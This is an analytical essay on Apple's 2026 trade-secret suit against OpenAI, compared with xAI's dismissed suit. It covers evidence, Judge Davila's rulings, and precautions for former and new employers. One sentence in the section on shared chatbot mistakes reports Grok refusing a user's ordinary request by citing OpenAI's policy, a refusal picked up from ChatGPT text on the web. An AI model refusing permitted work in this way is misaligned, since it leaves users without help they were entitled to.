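The clearest difference between Apple's suit and xAI's is the alleged instruction to job candidates. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) reports that, according to Apple, OpenAI asked candidates to bring "Actual parts" and prototypes for "show and tell" sessions. The items allegedly included batteries and main logic boards, the circuit boards that carry a device's processor. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Apple says OpenAI also requested "CAD/design artifacts" (computer-aided design material) for a required "Technical Deep Dive" presentation.

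Lin found no sign that Li would have to reveal secrets to give his talk, but someone who brings an unreleased prototype to an interview can hardly avoid revealing them. The request would be less damaging if candidates could satisfy it with parts from a phone already on sale, because anyone may buy one and take it apart. Apple's claim therefore depends partly on which parts OpenAI wanted and whether candidates brought any. A request for design files is harder to explain, because buying a phone does not give anyone access to them.

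Tan's career also makes it easier for Apple to allege knowledge. Lin thought an OpenAI engineer listening to Li might not realise that a method was one of xAI's secrets. After 24 years at Apple, Tan presumably knew what it kept secret, at least until he left. Apple says he used its internal project names when he interviewed its employees. According to Cult of Mac, OpenAI has replied by pointing to a website that lists Apple's code names. If outsiders could read a name online, Tan's use of it is poor evidence that he had secret information, although he might still have known which projects to ask about.

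Apple also accuses OpenAI of helping recruits avoid Apple's security checks. It alleges that recruits received an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", that described how the company examines departing employees' devices. OpenAI allegedly advised some of them not to say where they were going, so that they would keep their access longer. Staying quiet about a new employer can be innocent, because companies often remove people immediately if they are leaving for a competitor. It is harder to think of an innocent reason to circulate the document about forensic checks.

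Apple's other important allegation about use is that OpenAI got one of Apple's partners to perform a secret metal-finishing process by misleading the partner into thinking that Apple had agreed. The DTSA lists misrepresentation among the improper means. If Apple can prove the deception and show that the process is secret, this claim, which does not depend on what anyone brought to an interview, may be simpler than any based on recruitment.

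### The engineer who kept a laptop

Liu's alleged conduct resembles Li's, but it happened at a different time. Apple says Liu kept a company laptop when he left and then discovered he could still open Apple's network storage. JURIST quotes a message in which he allegedly called this "so funny". He allegedly downloaded dozens of files, including material about unreleased products.

Li allegedly copied xAI's code while he still worked for xAI, and he never started work at OpenAI. Liu already worked at OpenAI when he allegedly downloaded Apple's files. That removes one obstacle to vicarious liability, but Apple must still connect the downloading to his work there. In the xAI case, Lin's tentative ruling before the February dismissal required that the employee intended the act at least partly to benefit the employer.

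OpenAI's response, *Apple is getting this wrong*, published on 3 August 2026, reproduces messages in which Liu's former colleagues asked him to help them find files and remember technical decisions. The requests continued into March. If Liu opened Apple's files to help Apple, he was not doing OpenAI's work. One Apple employee who was added to a conversation with him called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave, which suggests that not everyone at Apple thought the arrangement was proper.

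The messages make some of Liu's contact with Apple's information look innocent, but OpenAI selected them, and helping a colleague find a schematic does not explain why he would download dozens of files. OpenAI also says that Apple commonly fails to cut off former employees' access, which may help OpenAI argue that Apple did not take reasonable measures to protect its secrets. That argument is probably weak, because the law does not require perfect security and Apple describes many other precautions.

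The two sides' forensic experts also disagree. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple's expert concluded that in March 2026 Liu used a file containing Apple trade secrets. The defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform, but that finding doesn't rule out other uses.

### OpenAI's denial and Apple's warning

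OpenAI denies having or wanting any of Apple's secrets, and says Tan has always told his team not to use confidential information from other companies. It moved to dismiss the case in early August. Reuters' *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) reported its argument that Apple had neither identified a protectable secret nor plausibly alleged misappropriation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple’s Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the suit an attempt to make up for Apple's "shortcomings in the market for talent", an accusation similar to one OpenAI had made against xAI.

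Apple replied that OpenAI was relying on text messages and its own interview guide, which a judge should not consider on a motion to dismiss, Cult of Mac reports. In the xAI case, OpenAI had faced the same restriction on using recruiting emails that explained a suspicious link. Apple also cited the Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling on identifying trade secrets and argued that describing them in detail in a public filing would reveal them.

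The companies also disagree about whether Apple warned OpenAI before suing. On 23 February 2026 Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees who had kept confidential information. Minutes later he sent Chang a second email, thanking him for a phone call they had never had. He had meant it for a former Apple employee named Wang. OpenAI emphasizes this mistake and says Apple never raised its lawsuit's specific accusations before filing.

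OpenAI's account is somewhat unfair to Apple. Gross apologised only for the second email, so the first seems to have reached the person he intended. OpenAI also quotes Apple as saying that it was "resolving any issues", but Gross's email used those words about Wang, who had offered to cooperate. OpenAI therefore had some warning that former Apple employees might have kept information. How much this helps Apple depends on whether the letter Gross sent with the email named particular people and files.

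### What the judge has done so far

Judge Edward Davila, who is hearing Apple's case in San Jose, does not have to follow Lin's ruling. In 2015 he let Autodesk's claim against a rival software company continue because the rival's program had the same bugs. But in August 2023 he dismissed Apple's trade-secret claim against Rivos, a chip start-up that had hired many of its engineers, though he allowed Apple to amend it. Apple had accused several engineers of keeping confidential files but, like xAI, had difficulty connecting those files to the start-up itself. Apple and Rivos settled in 2024.

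On 13 October 2026 Davila gave Apple access to some of the kinds of evidence xAI had lacked. He ordered OpenAI to hand over the guides, scripts and other documents it used when interviewing Apple employees for its hardware group. He also required forensic copies of devices that the defendants had already collected, and allowed Apple to question Tan and Liu under oath. The defendants had 14 days to respond to the requests, or five days for material they had already gathered.

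Similar documents about Li's interview might have shown whether OpenAI had asked him for xAI's methods or only for an example of his work. xAI did not seek an injunction in its suit against OpenAI and never obtained such documents through it. Apple did seek an injunction, gave the defendants a preliminary list of its secrets, and argued that electronic traces might disappear if it had to wait. Davila agreed that they might, so Apple got evidence from OpenAI while the motion to dismiss was pending.

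Judge Davila refused to order early disclosure of all OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and he postponed Apple's requests that used the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he thought too vague. OpenAI had objected that Apple wanted to rummage through a competitor's files, and Davila called that concern "not entirely frivolous". His approach shows that a judge can give a plaintiff the interview records without giving it access to all of a rival's engineering work.

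At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's confidential information. But he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device or archive that might contain its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer then offered to limit the inspections to a small number of employees. The proposed injunction would restrict the use of information without keeping anyone from working at OpenAI, so it fits the DTSA and California law much better than an order based on inevitable disclosure would.

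Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI agreed at the same hearing not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Neither promise is an admission. If OpenAI has none of Apple's secrets, as it says, a promise not to use them barely restricts it.

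In the latest known ruling, in late October, Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and about the devices and tools its employees use, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). There is no known decision on the injunction or the motion to dismiss as of early December 2026.

An injunction would be a bad sign for OpenAI's motion to dismiss, because a plaintiff normally has to show more to get an injunction than to survive such a motion. But Davila could find the evidence against Liu strong and still think the case against OpenAI incomplete. In xAI's case, Lin restrained Li in September 2025 and then twice dismissed the claims against OpenAI. That outcome is less likely for Apple because it accuses OpenAI's chief hardware officer, whose instructions to candidates would normally count as the company's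 own.

OpenAI may soon make the opposite argument. Hours before the October hearing, it said that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and later returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI asked Davila for time to investigate a possible counterclaim. Apple said it had found no evidence for the accusation.

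To hold Apple liable, OpenAI would need the kind of facts it said xAI lacked. If the employee presented the plans after returning to Apple, as part of the new job, Apple could be vicariously liable for the disclosure. If the employee presented them while Apple was still recruiting him or her, and the executives only listened, Apple could cite Lin's June order to argue that passive receipt is not acquisition.

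## Evidence a former employer needs and precautions a new employer can take

If its suit had survived, xAI would eventually have needed evidence of what OpenAI did with xAI's information. A company that suspects a rival of copying a metal part can buy the product and measure it, but it is much harder to determine from a chatbot how its developers trained it.

### Why a finished model reveals so little

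To build a chatbot, engineers write code that feeds text to a model and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. They also choose how much of the text is computer code, mathematics or conversation, and settings such as the penalty that Dana, the invented engineer, revealed in her interview. Customers get only the trained model, while the code, the data mix and the settings stay on the company's computers. A customer who notices better answers cannot tell which of these caused the improvement.

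Competitors also reach similar results independently. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with comparable scores on many tests, along with a paper explaining its training method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, but it was hard to tell from outside DeepSeek how much of the result was the company's own work.

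Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden also asks how a plaintiff can connect a stolen file to a model's abilities when the people who built the model can't fully explain them. She quotes Sam Altman, who said in May 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar admission in April 2025.

In court, a former employer wants to know where a training method came from, whereas interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Even a complete explanation of how a model solves equations would not show whether an engineer found the model's training settings through fifty experiments or copied them from an old employer's file.

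The new employer's records might show whether it used the secret. Software companies normally keep a history of every change to their code, with its author and date, as well as logs of their training runs. Suppose Dana's new employer, Birch, changed the penalty to her old employer's exact value three days after she arrived, without running any experiments first. An expert could find that in an afternoon without understanding how the model works inside, but the former employer would first have to persuade a judge to let the expert see the records, which is harder.

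The former employer also does not have to trace its secret to a particular ability of the model. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw describes *Oakwood Laboratories v. Thanoo* (2021), in which the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected a trial judge's view that "use" under the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires copying. The appeals court counted speeding up research as use. On that reading, a laboratory that skips an expensive experiment because a recruit says it failed at xAI has used xAI's information, even though nothing of xAI's ends up in the model.

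The model's opacity is a bigger problem when the court calculates damages. To recover a rival's unjust gain, the former employer must estimate how much the secret contributed to a product that hundreds of people improved. It may have to accept a reasonable royalty instead.

### Signs that courts have accepted

Some plaintiffs have persuaded judges to infer from a rival's products that it used their trade secrets. WeRide, which develops self-driving cars, accused its former hardware director, Kun Huang, of taking source code to a competitor, Zhong Zhi Xing, and its affiliate AllRide. Huang's last day at WeRide was 13 August 2018. On 22 October he appeared at a recruiting event where the competitor showed a video of a car driving with nobody in the driver's seat, stopping for pedestrians and overtaking slower vehicles. WeRide's expert, Matthew Walter, said that nobody could have developed those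 abilities independently in ten weeks.

In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2019), Judge Edward Davila, who is now hearing Apple's case against OpenAI, treated the speed as one of four signs. Huang had a senior technical job at the competitor. The competitor's cars had radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide's did. Walter saw no inherent advantage in that position, but WeRide's code for perceiving the road would work only with the radar there. Davila also thought WeRide could probably show that the competitor had reason to know what Huang had done. He granted an injunction and let each side examine the other's source code.

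The ten weeks were weak evidence because Walter counted from Huang's departure, but the competitor already had a team of engineers before Huang joined. WeRide itself had started in early 2017 and completed a test on public roads that June. The radar and Huang's conduct made the speed look more suspicious. Six days before he left, he had copied 1,192 files to a USB drive and erased his company laptop.

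The equivalent in AI would be a model that suddenly matched a rival's best results soon after an engineer changed jobs. This would usually prove little, because large laboratories release better models every few months and take months to prepare each one. If a model appeared ten weeks after a hire, most of its abilities would come from earlier work. The inference would be stronger against a small company that had never trained a large model and could not afford the necessary experiments. Tishler cites *Yeiser v. Teknor Apex* (2017), in which the defendant allegedly could not build a compact garden hose until it received the plaintiff's designs. OpenAI, by contrast, had trained language models for years before xAI existed.

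Pointless similarities are better evidence of copying than rapid progress is, because a competitor has no reason to reproduce them. In *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al* (2015), Autodesk pointed to errors that its drawing program, AutoCAD, shared with a program from ZWSoft, a Chinese rival. When a user tried to shade a drawing of a clover and some petals by clicking at a point away from both, each program coloured the petals and left the clover blank. Both programs also failed to trim certain lines where two shapes overlapped.

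Davila, who also heard that case, refused to dismiss it. He thought it unreasonable to require Autodesk to specify, before discovery, exactly how ZWSoft had used the code, since only ZWSoft knew. His decision is compatible with Judge Lin's rulings against xAI, although it sounds more generous. The shared errors suggested that someone at ZWSoft had used Autodesk's code, whereas xAI had no comparable fact about OpenAI.

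Autodesk's inference turned out to be right. ZWSoft at first denied the accusation, but then discovered that an employee had improperly used AutoCAD material and withdrew the program from sale, as Autodesk (2015) announced when the companies settled. Autodesk had also heard from an insider. ZWSoft said a former employee had approached Autodesk after failing to get a bigger bonus, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al*. A defendant can attack the credibility of a witness with a grudge, but in an AI case, testimony from someone who saw the stolen file in use would probably be stronger evidence than any comparison of chatbots.

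Two chatbots can make the same odd mistake because they learned from the same web pages. In December 2023, Grok refused a user's request because it would break OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had picked some up by accident. A match would be more convincing evidence of copying if it involved something that had never been public, such as a rival's internal name for a project. Companies can also plant meaningless markers in their code, though they will normally find those markers in a rival's code only after a judge allows a search.

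Patent filings are another sign visible from outside the company. 3D Systems, which makes 3D printers, sued a start-up called Intrepid Automation and its founders, who had left 3D Systems. According to Beck Reed Riden, a 2022 order in that case, *3D Systems v. Wynne*, depended partly on patent filings that were similar to 3D Systems' alleged secrets. Crowell & Moring's *Vigilance as a Virtue* describes how a company called Coda accused Goodyear of patenting its ideas for a self-inflating tyre. Coda had received an email from a retired Goodyear employee who had seen the news and thought Goodyear had copied Coda.

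In AI the equivalent would be a patent or research paper that described an unusual training method soon after the engineer who knew it had moved. It would be good evidence if the details matched closely and the engineer was one of the authors. But laboratories have a strong reason not to patent their best methods, because a patent application makes them public. A paper that reported a long series of experiments leading to the method would help the new employer by suggesting independent work.

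### What to do before suing

Lin told xAI in March 2026 that it should have finished investigating before it sued. She did not prescribe specific steps, so the details come from lawyers' advice and other cases.

A former employer can look for evidence first in its own logs. Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* recommends monitoring valuable employees more closely when they are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or showing signs of resigning. Xuechen Li, the engineer xAI accused of copying its code, was doing all three in July 2025. If xAI had checked his transfers before he left on 1 August, it could have confronted him a week after the alleged upload instead of seventeen days after.

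Investigators should compare an employee's recent activity with a normal period. Huang downloaded more than 400 megabytes on only one day in the four months before May 2018, but on at least four days in the next three months, when he was thinking of leaving. Investigators should also copy the drive of the employee's laptop before another employee uses the laptop, because ordinary use can overwrite deleted files.

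The former employer then has to decide which information to claim as trade secrets, and a short list is usually better than a long one. WeRide described ten secrets in a twenty-page document. For mapping, it claimed only its own algorithms, not mapping for self-driving cars in general, and Davila accepted the description. 3D Systems, which sought about $30 million, listed twelve secrets and refused to add detail. Wilson Elser, one of the law firms that defended Intrepid, says in *Monks McCloskey Potiker Score Massive Win for 3D Printing Client* that the judge rejected all the trade-secret claims without a trial because of those deficiencies. Holland & Knight (2026) describes another plaintiff, APT, which lost because it never tied its many expert reports and technical files to defined secrets.

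The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 2025 gives plaintiffs under the DTSA more time to define their secrets. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue to Require That Trade Secrets Be Defined* explains that the court considered whether a secret is described in sufficient detail to be a question of fact, best resolved after discovery. But the note also describes a plaintiff that persuaded a jury and still lost because it had defined its secrets badly. An AI company that sues over its "training methods" risks the same result. It would do better to name one method, explain what the method achieved and show how it differs from everything in published papers. This also gives investigators something specific to look for in the rival's products.

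By the day it sues, the former employer should ask the engineer and the new employer in writing to preserve their records. Beck Reed Riden treats this as essential, because a company accused of using stolen code has the most to gain from losing its engineering history. The injunction in the WeRide case barred the defendants from destroying evidence. Renda, a reporter for Courthouse News, wrote that Davila later extended it to another company, Kazir, after WeRide complained that business was continuing as usual. In 2020 Davila found that AllRide, Huang and WeRide's former chief executive had destroyed evidence, and he struck out their defences as a penalty. Preserving messages is especially urgent because apps such as Signal, which OpenAI's recruiter used with both xAI engineers, let users delete them automatically. The letter should also name the missing files, so that the new employer cannot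 claim it did not know about them.

Suing the engineer alone is usually the safest way to start, for the same reasons that xAI's case against Li was stronger than its case against OpenAI. The judge may allow subpoenas to the new employer, but that employer may keep using the secret in the meantime. Suing both at once makes more sense when there is some outside sign that the new employer is using the secret, which WeRide had and xAI lacked when it sued OpenAI.

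A former employer that sues also risks a counterclaim. In 2021 a 3D Systems employee, Evan Kuester, expressed interest in a job at Intrepid, signed a nondisclosure agreement and toured its premises, where he saw unreleased products. He then decided to stay at 3D Systems. When 3D Systems sued, Intrepid counterclaimed that Kuester had passed on what he saw. It relied partly on internal 3D Systems emails, which it probably obtained because of the lawsuit. In August 2026 a jury awarded Intrepid $11.7 million, more than half of it as punishment for wilful misappropriation, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2026), another of Intrepid's law firms.

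### What a hiring company can do

Lawyers recommend that employers take precautions when they hire, although Lin's two dismissals do not require any. An employer has good reason to follow this advice, because a judge in Chicago might let a claim like xAI's proceed.

Fenwick advises companies to ask new employees to certify that they have no confidential information from former employers. OpenAI says it already has a similar agreement. But Li allegedly revealed secrets in an interview, before he would have signed anything as an employee, so companies should warn candidates when they first invite them to interview. They could tell candidates plainly to bring no files and to refuse any question they cannot answer without revealing a secret.

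A company can also reduce the risk by changing what it asks candidates to present. A published paper or an invented problem is safer than the candidate's latest project, though interviewers learn less about what the person has achieved. As a compromise, the company can let candidates explain their role and reasoning while leaving out unpublished settings, results and failed experiments. If it approves the topic and keeps a copy of its instructions, it can answer an accusation like xAI's with written records, which are much better evidence than a recruiter's memory.

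If a candidate reveals a secret anyway, interviewers should know to stop the candidate, leave the secret out of their notes and tell a company lawyer. The June order left open the argument that a company encourages theft by continuing to recruit a candidate it knows is leaking secrets. The company could probably still hire the candidate, but it should first state in writing that it does not want the information.

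An email that an interviewer sends after the interview may create more legal risk for the new employer than the interview itself. In *3D Systems, Inc. v. Wynne et al*, a 2024 order on Intrepid's claims from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, the judge considered a message from a 3D Systems sales director who had allegedly concluded from Kuester's information that Intrepid's design was a serious threat. The judge reasoned that the director could only have reached that conclusion by using the information. Lin might not accept such a broad definition of use, but an engineer who writes "xAI tried this and it failed, so we should drop it" has plainly acted on what the candidate said.

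When a recruit starts work, the new employer can block personal cloud accounts on its machines and ask whether the recruit still has any of a former employer's files. It should not let its own engineers search the recruit's devices, because they might read a competitor's code while looking for it. An outside forensic firm can do the search and report only whether there is a problem. That report could still be used against the company, as a report by investigators hired for Uber's purchase of Otto later became evidence for Waymo. The company should therefore order a search only if it is willing to act on the result.

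Dated records of experiments, code changes and the papers that engineers relied on are the best defence against a claim that a company could not have developed something by itself. AllRide answered WeRide's point about the radar with a picture of a Waymo car, but Waymo's radar sat further back on the roof. If AllRide had design notes from before Huang arrived, they would have been far more persuasive. A company can also keep a recruit off the project closest to their old work for a few months, though it may have hired them for that project.

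Questioning recruits could backfire, because a company that learns a recruit has stolen files can no longer say it did not know. Lin's rulings put great weight on the employer's knowledge. Asking nothing would still be a poor policy, because ignorance does not protect an employer that had reason to know, or one whose recruit uses stolen code at work. A warning is useful evidence against a charge of inducement, but only checks and supervision do much to prevent recruits from using stolen material.

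### Staff and secrecy

The precautions can also burden honest engineers. An engineer who has spent three years on unpublished work may have little to show a new employer, whereas someone who has published papers can easily discuss them in an interview. A company may also read the download logs of employees who sell some shares to buy a house. Lin's rulings do not stop a former employer from naming people in a complaint while accusing them only of leaving, as xAI's amended complaint did with two of its former staff.

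Companies that doubt they can win in court may rely more on keeping secrets from their own employees. xAI said Li could see every part of its technology. Dividing up that access would have limited what one person could take and strengthened xAI's claim to have protected its secrets, but it would also have made it harder for a small team to find faults in one another's work. There is no known evidence that any AI company has tightened access because of Lin's rulings.

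Evidence from other industries suggests that legal restrictions affect whether people change jobs. Michigan made noncompete agreements enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming later found that inventors there became less likely to change employers, especially those who specialised in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do. But Lin applied rules that already governed California employers rather than changing the law as Michigan did, so the dismissal is less likely to have a visible effect.

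Tishler predicted that AI companies would welcome the first dismissal, but no known study has compared researchers' moves between AI laboratories before and after either ruling. A comparison would have to separate the effect of the rulings from other reasons researchers move, including pay, access to computing power and disagreements with management. Apple sued OpenAI less than four weeks after the June order, so the order evidently did not persuade every employer that such suits were hopeless.
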